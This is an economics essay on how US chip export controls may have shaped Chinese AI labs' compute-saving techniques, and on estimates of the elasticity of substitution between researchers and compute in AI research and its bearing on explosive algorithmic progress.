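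The US loosened its policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including the more powerful H200. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping more.

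Chinese companies could also generally rent advanced chips in other countries legally. On November 16, 2026, the US government moved to limit this by requiring exporters to get a license to supply any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A think tank forecast that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of the year (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

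Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

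### How large the shock was

Epoch AI gives both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two of the smuggling cases. In one, chips priced at $180 million resold for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. In the other, chips priced at $50 million resold for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent. These premiums are roughly the size of the energy price rises of the 1970s and 1980s.

If chips doubled in price and wages stayed the same, a laboratory would use about 60 percent more labor per chip-hour at σ = 0.7. In Acemoglu's model with a constant cost per tool, new methods would eventually raise the productivity of compute relative to labor by only 17 percent. With the strongest state dependence, relative productivity would at most double. Laboratories that rented chips abroad may have paid a smaller premium, though others probably couldn't get enough chips at any price. Even a tenfold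 rise in the shadow price of chips would raise relative productivity by only about 70 percent in the constant-cost version of the model.

Those effects are small compared with the savings people often credit to the controls. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, which came out a few months earlier. The figure for o1 is speculative. If algorithms everywhere improved tenfold a year, the fastest rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, four months of progress would explain only a twofold saving. Expensive chips are unlikely to explain all of the remaining saving.

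Chinese laboratories also have less money. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. With constant returns to scale, a smaller budget reduces labor and compute in the same proportion, but lower wages raise the ratio of labor to compute. Early-career researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. So Chinese laboratories would have had some reason to use more labor per chip-hour even without export controls.

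### The techniques

DeepSeek's technical reports describe most of the best-known savings. When a language model generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token, and in a long conversation these records can fill much of a chip's memory. Latent attention stores them in compressed form. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93.3 percent less memory for these records than its previous large model and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast.

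V2 and its successor V3 also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for any one token. This design and V2's other changes cut its training costs by 42.5 percent compared with the earlier model.

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training V3 with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that this lets an H800 do about 1.5 times as many operations per second. Less precise numbers can make training fail, so DeepSeek first compared the two formats on smaller models, where the loss differed by less than 0.25 percent.

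The H800's slow connections especially hurt mixture-of-experts models, because tokens constantly have to move between chips. According to DeepSeek, communication would have taken about as long as computation. Its engineers therefore overlapped the two and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores for communication. If each task took an hour on its own, doing one after the other would take two hours. With perfect overlap, both would finish in about 1.2 hours, slightly more than an hour because the computation would have only 112 cores.

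DeepSeek's later V3.2 model uses sparse attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. V3.2 first scores the earlier tokens with a calculation that takes less compute, then compares each token with only the 2,048 that score highest. At the end of a 100,000-token text, that is about 2 percent of the earlier tokens, although the scoring step still covers all of them.

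Other Chinese companies have worked on similar problems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* credits Alibaba with number formats that can halve the memory its models need, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, with training a model to run on 4-bit numbers. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024).

### Whether scarcity was the cause

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats China's open models as an adaptation to the export controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) more cautiously suggests that compute scarcity "likely incentivized" many of the innovations Chinese developers have published.

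Communication scheduling is the best evidence for this view, because it compensated for the specific weakness of the chip that was still available under the controls. British inventors similarly built machines to suit Indian cotton. The other techniques save compute or memory on any chip, so they would have been worth developing even without the controls. Google researchers, for example, were already building large mixture-of-experts language models in 2017.

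A proper test would compare how much compute Chinese and American developers needed to reach the same capability before and after October 2022. That is difficult because DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023 and have no record from before the controls. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but this comparison also starts too late to show what the controls changed.

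Scarcity could even have slowed innovation. Epoch AI thinks laboratories with more compute are more likely to find new algorithms faster, because they can test more ideas and because many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. It also suggests that a laboratory with little compute may take more risks on unusual algorithms, since it loses less from a failed run than a larger competitor would. Slower innovation wouldn't contradict the theory of directed technical change, which predicts what researchers will work on rather than how much they will discover.

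American laboratories also have strong reasons to save compute. At 2024 spending levels, an algorithm that cut research compute by 10 percent would save MiniMax about $14 million a year and OpenAI $500 million, so OpenAI could afford to put far more people on the problem. But American companies keep much of what they find secret, while many Chinese companies publish their models and methods.

The controls may have encouraged that openness. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that a company without enough chips to serve its customers can release its model for others to run. Scarcity could thus make Chinese efficiency work more visible without increasing the amount of it. Companies may also underreport the hardware they use, since one that used smuggled chips has good reason not to mention them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that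 the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their hardware.

Some of the efficient models may also have relied more on banned chips than their developers have disclosed. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The research group Unemployment Labs looked for traces of these patterns in published models and found that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that can't be exported to China without a license. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) reports that the method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

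The pattern identifies the chips that created a model's starting values, which may not be the chips that trained it, and it doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Outside checks are limited, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 matches the older generation that includes the H800, so the finding doesn't undermine the case for its communication scheduling. The finding matters more for recent work because Blackwell chips have special hardware for sparse attention, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. This way of saving compute may therefore make the banned chips more useful to DeepSeek.

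Chinese laboratories may also have saved compute by training on the outputs of other companies' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that this could reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability several times over, though probably not tenfold. These savings depend on another company having already done the research, so a laboratory at the frontier could not get them by reorganizing its own work.

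### Cheaper models or cheaper research

Nearly all of DeepSeek's documented techniques are compute-saving algorithms, though some of them make experiments cheaper as a side effect.

| Technique | What it mainly makes cheaper | Effect on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Running models | Helps experiments that generate a lot of text |
| Mixture of experts | Training and running models | Helps if the test models use the same design |
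| 8-bit training | Training | Helps if small runs use the same number format |
| Overlapping communication | Training on many chips | Little help for runs on one or a few chips |
| Sparse attention | Processing long texts | Helps experiments on long texts |

The emphasis on running models fits where the chip shortage had the greatest effect. Mint reported in 2025 that Chinese laboratories could still train excellent models but struggled to serve their users, and Moonshot acknowledged complaints that Kimi K2 was very slow. Laboratories may therefore have had a stronger incentive to save compute when serving users than when doing research.

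DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost for V3 is also a poor guide to its research, because the company explicitly left out earlier research and experiments. It counted 2.788 million H800-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. If final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or Z.ai, its total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $45 million.

Denain and Wu's estimates for those two companies are the best available evidence on how Chinese laboratories divide their compute. They took total research compute spending from the companies' stock-market filings and estimated the cost of final training runs from the compute each released model needed.

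Final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute. If a laboratory with that split learned to do the same research with half the experimental compute, the share would rise to about 17.5 percent. Z.ai's share, 12.3 percent, is much closer to OpenAI's. MiniMax's 22.6 percent looks more like a change in research methods, but about 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind those models from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its total leaves out research on hardware it owns.

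The share might also be higher at MiniMax because a company that follows the leaders can skip experiments whose results it already knows or can guess. Denain and Wu consider the evidence for this inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

The similar splits provide little evidence that scarce chips changed how these companies do research, but they don't rule it out. If 8-bit training reduces the chip time needed for experiments and final runs by the same proportion, the split stays the same. It also stays the same if a laboratory finds a way to test ideas with less chip time and uses all the time it saves to run more tests.

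A better measure would be how much research labor Chinese laboratories use per unit of experimental compute, compared with American laboratories. Epoch AI has separated staff costs from research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai but could not do so for Anthropic. Even with that figure, the comparison would have to account for wage differences, because lower wages would lead a laboratory to use more labor whether or not its chips were scarce.

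The November 2026 rule may provide a clearer test than the controls of 2022. MiniMax rents all its research compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the $141 million it spent in a year would rent about 8,000 chips around the clock, more than ten times the new threshold. If the United States refuses licenses and much of that capacity is outside China, MiniMax could suddenly lose access to many of its chips. Because it is now listed, its accounts might show whether it responds by hiring more researchers, running fewer experiments or training smaller models.

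## What estimates for AI laboratories say about the elasticity

Computing power became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while AI researchers did not. Whitfill and Wu used this change in relative prices to estimate σ for AI laboratories for the first time. One of their two estimates implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes, and the other implies that they are close to perfect complements.

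### Four firms over a decade

A firm that minimizes its costs uses more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, and σ measures how much more. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

ln(K_res/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K_res is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Each firm has its own constant, so a firm that has always used a lot of compute per person does not distort the result. The estimates assume that AI systems did no research labor before 2025.

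The sample covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. It has 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although counting from those starting years gives only 25. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include operations and product staff. Wages come partly from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each firm was probably using, adjusted for their speed.

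Research compute is the least reliable figure. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm and year, dividing the training compute of each firm's known models by three. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If so, research compute would be nine times the compute of the released models rather than a third of it.

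If an error of that size were the same everywhere, it would change only the constant in the simple regression above. But the ratio may well have changed over time. At the Allen Institute for AI, an earlier study found that development took about as much compute as final runs, while for Olmo 3 it took 4.6 times as much.

### Two models, two answers

The equation above gives a σ of 2.58. Allowing for errors in the data, the 95 percent range is about 1.3 to 3.9.

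Whitfill and Wu's other model assumes that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, K_tra. This adds a term to the regression:

ln(K_res/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(K_tra) + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that staff and experiments work only in fixed proportions. The range of uncertainty extends up to about 0.7, so this result does not contradict the manufacturing estimate that Epoch AI uses.

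The answers differ because compute became cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, but the largest models use a thousand times as much compute. A full-size experiment then costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. Over the decade, firms' spending on research compute rose relative to their spending on staff. This rise implies that σ is above one if the input is compute, whose relative price fell, but below one if the input is full-size experiments, whose relative price rose.

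The table shows how the estimates change with the sample and the method. Standard errors, in parentheses, allow for errors in the data except in the last row.

| Version | Observations | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
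| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The evidence that compute and labor are substitutes is weaker than the main estimate suggests. With different compute prices, the estimate for compute falls below one, and in three of the five alternative versions its 95 percent range includes one. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar across the versions.

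The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more basic problem. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. If σ were zero, firms running a constant number of experiments would have kept a constant number of staff, but staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year toward the end of the period. The regression can still give a σ near zero because it can attribute that growth to training compute, whose coefficient isn't constrained to equal 1 − σ as the theory requires.

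A rough calculation that does enforce it gives a much higher σ. If training compute grew fourfold a year while the price of compute fell 30 percent a year relative to wages, the cost of a full-size experiment rose 2.8-fold a year relative to wages. If the number of experiments stayed constant, staff growth of two- to threefold a year implies a σ between 0.7 and 1.1. I would not put much weight on this range either, because the staff counts include people who do no research, but it shows how little the data support a value of zero.

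### What the elasticity means for explosive growth

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do all the research labor could improve algorithms explosively on a fixed stock of chips. In their equation for progress, φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, λ allows for duplicated work, and γ is the weight on compute.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Research effort has a ceiling, so past discoveries alone have to speed up progress |
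| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | More AI labor always raises effort, but less than in proportion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Effort eventually grows in proportion to AI labor |

These conditions are easier to understand if φ and λ are combined into r = λ/(1 − φ), where r is the returns to research effort, not the price of compute. When φ is below one, explosive growth requires r > 1 if σ is above one, and (1 − γ)r > 1 if σ is exactly one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan and colleagues cite estimates from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

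Those values of r are high enough for explosive growth if σ is above one. If σ is one and compute's weight γ is two thirds, (1 − γ)r is 0.4 to 0.6, short of the 1 needed for explosive growth. Compute's weight would have to be below 17 percent at the low estimate of r, or 47 percent at the high one. So even if Jones is right that σ is one in the long run, that would remove the ceiling but not produce explosive growth at anything like today's cost shares, unless better algorithms also made experiments more productive.

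### Elasticity or biased progress

Compute per researcher could also have risen because research technology changed, rather than because compute got cheaper. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot distinguish these explanations. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, explain that estimating σ requires either changes in input prices unrelated to the bias of technical progress or assumptions about that bias.

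Grossman and Oberfield's *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) compares the problem to estimating a demand curve from past prices and sales. If both supply and demand have shifted, the data don't trace out either curve.

With the productivity terms a_K for compute and a_L for labor, the regression for AI laboratories becomes

ln(K_res/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × ln(a_K/a_L) + constant

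Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and compute per researcher rises 380-fold. With no biased progress, σ is 2.58. But the same figures fit other values of σ too:

| σ | Biased progress needed to explain the same data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Labor becomes 380 times as productive relative to compute |
| 0.5 | Labor becomes about 14,000 times as productive relative to compute |
| 1.5 | Compute becomes about 145 times as productive relative to labor |
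| 2.58 | None |

Better software lets one person launch and monitor many more runs than before, so the first row is less far-fetched than it may look. If every run takes a fixed amount of attention and that amount falls 380-fold, each researcher can use 380 times as much compute without any substitution.

Whitfill and Wu's two models amount to different assumptions about this bias. When compute is the input, they assume no bias. When near-frontier experiments are the input, they assume that a unit of compute becomes less productive in research as the largest models grow, so a_K is x/K_tra, where x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. Substituting this into the equation above gives exactly their longer regression. The gap between 2.58 and −0.10 is therefore an example of the problem Diamond and colleagues identified, and more data of the same kind would not close it.

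Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the higher estimate of 2.58. If compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but it changed enormously. This is a good reason to doubt 2.58, though a weaker reason to believe −0.10, because adding a control can make an estimate worse when both models are wrong.

They also tried to isolate price changes unrelated to research technology, using the general level of skilled wages where each firm is based as an instrument. The results barely changed. But over ten years, skilled wages rose steadily and research tools steadily improved, so the two could be correlated only because both were trending upward. Local wages also predict relative prices much less well once the regression controls for training compute. The usual measure of an instrument's strength falls from 125 to 9.9, just under the minimum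 of 10 that economists commonly use.

Oberfield and Raval compared many manufacturing plants, which let them avoid assumptions about how technology changes over time. They estimated a σ of about 0.5 within plants and 0.7 for the whole sector. The sector figure is larger because higher wages also shift sales toward plants that use less labor. There are far too few AI laboratories to use the same method.

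### Short run or long run

Ten years of falling compute prices gave laboratories time to develop methods that use a lot of compute, so 2.58 may be a long-run elasticity. In Acemoglu's model with a constant cost per tool, a long-run σ of 2.58 corresponds to a short-run σ of about 1.6. With half-strength state dependence, the short-run σ would be about 1.4. At either value, labor and compute would still be substitutes, but a laboratory that suddenly got a lot of AI labor could substitute it for compute less easily than the estimate implies.

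The figure of −0.10 may be closer to a short-run elasticity. Grossman and Oberfield warn that a time trend in this kind of regression can absorb the long-run changes in prices and input use, leaving only the response to temporary changes. Training compute grew so steadily that controlling for it may have much the same effect. The time horizon could therefore explain part of the gap between the estimates, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since in Acemoglu's model a short-run σ of zero would rise to only 0.5 in the long run.

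Forethought argues for a higher σ in AI research partly because long-run estimates are higher than short-run ones. However, Oberfield and Raval already describe their estimate of 0.7 as a long-run elasticity, so there is less reason to adjust it upward for the long run. Jones's argument could still apply, because the estimate doesn't include methods that nobody had invented at the time.

The direction of the price change matters too. From 2014 to 2024 compute became cheap relative to labor, whereas automation would make labor cheap relative to compute. The CES formula treats these as movements along the same curve. But a firm can respond to cheap compute by running more experiments of a kind it already knows, while to respond to cheap labor it has to find ways to do without experiments. If AI multiplied labor 380-fold in the example above, the ratio of compute to labor would return to its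 2014 level, but the laboratory would still have the tools from a decade of increasingly large runs. Any larger increase would take the ratio outside the range of the data.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all labor as alike, so their estimates, like those from manufacturing, don't cover AI researchers that think faster or have better ideas than people.

### Whether near-frontier experiments are the real limit

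Four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Forethought had argued against the idea behind the frontier-experiments model, pointing out that algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. The compute used for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size runs the world's chips could support falls by about a fifth to a third each year.

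Growth in the number of researchers could have made up for some of that loss if σ is around 0.7, but not if it is zero, so steady progress is better evidence against perfect complements than against moderate ones. The other explanation is that researchers learned more from small runs. If x grew by a fifth to a half each year, the number of informative experiments would have stayed the same. That would be the kind of compute-saving progress that Whitfill and Wu rule out by holding x constant.

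One defense of the frontier-experiments model is that a few leading firms did much of the research, and their compute may have kept up with the size of their models even as the rest of the world's fell behind. Checking this would require records of those firms' research compute in each year, which the one-third assumption replaces.

Whitfill and Wu partly answer the objection that the CES formula is static by putting the formula inside an equation for progress. They leave out the possibility that better algorithms raise a_K, and including it would also change their estimate. If algorithms had made research compute a hundred times as productive in the earlier example, σ would be 1.5 instead of 2.58.

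### What better tests would look like

Work from the autumn of 2026 still relies on these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and list directed technical change among the topics for future research. Tadepalli cites only one of the two results, that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labor.

Cunningham and colleagues found a way to judge the current strength of the feedback from AI to AI research without knowing σ. They estimate that an acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research effort by at least 15 percent. A rough calculation from Anthropic staff's own reports gives 9 percent, which is probably too high. But forecasting still requires an estimate of σ, because σ affects how quickly this effect would shrink as compute became the bottleneck.

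Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing both labor and experimental compute across teams. Random assignment would solve the problem of biased progress, because a team's budget would no longer depend on its methods. It would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labor in place of additional people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

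The survey is cheap to run, but doubling an input gives little information about the elasticity σ. The table shows research effort when the number of researchers increases and compute stays the same, assuming equal weights on the two inputs.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

If a manager expected no gain from doubling the staff, that would be good evidence that σ is near zero. But no manager could reliably tell a gain of 38 percent from one of 41 percent, even though only the first implies a limit on the gains from adding staff. A hundredfold increase would make the two cases easy to distinguish, but nobody has managed such a team. The best argument for experiments with AI labor is that a laboratory could give a few teams a hundred times as much of it without hiring anyone.

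Even a well-run experiment on teams could underestimate σ for the laboratory. In Oberfield and Raval's data, about a third of the substitution came from shifts in production between plants, which a study of single plants would have missed. A laboratory with abundant labor could similarly move resources from projects that need many large runs to projects that need few. To measure this shift, the experiment would have to let teams choose their own research questions and then compare the value of answers to different questions.
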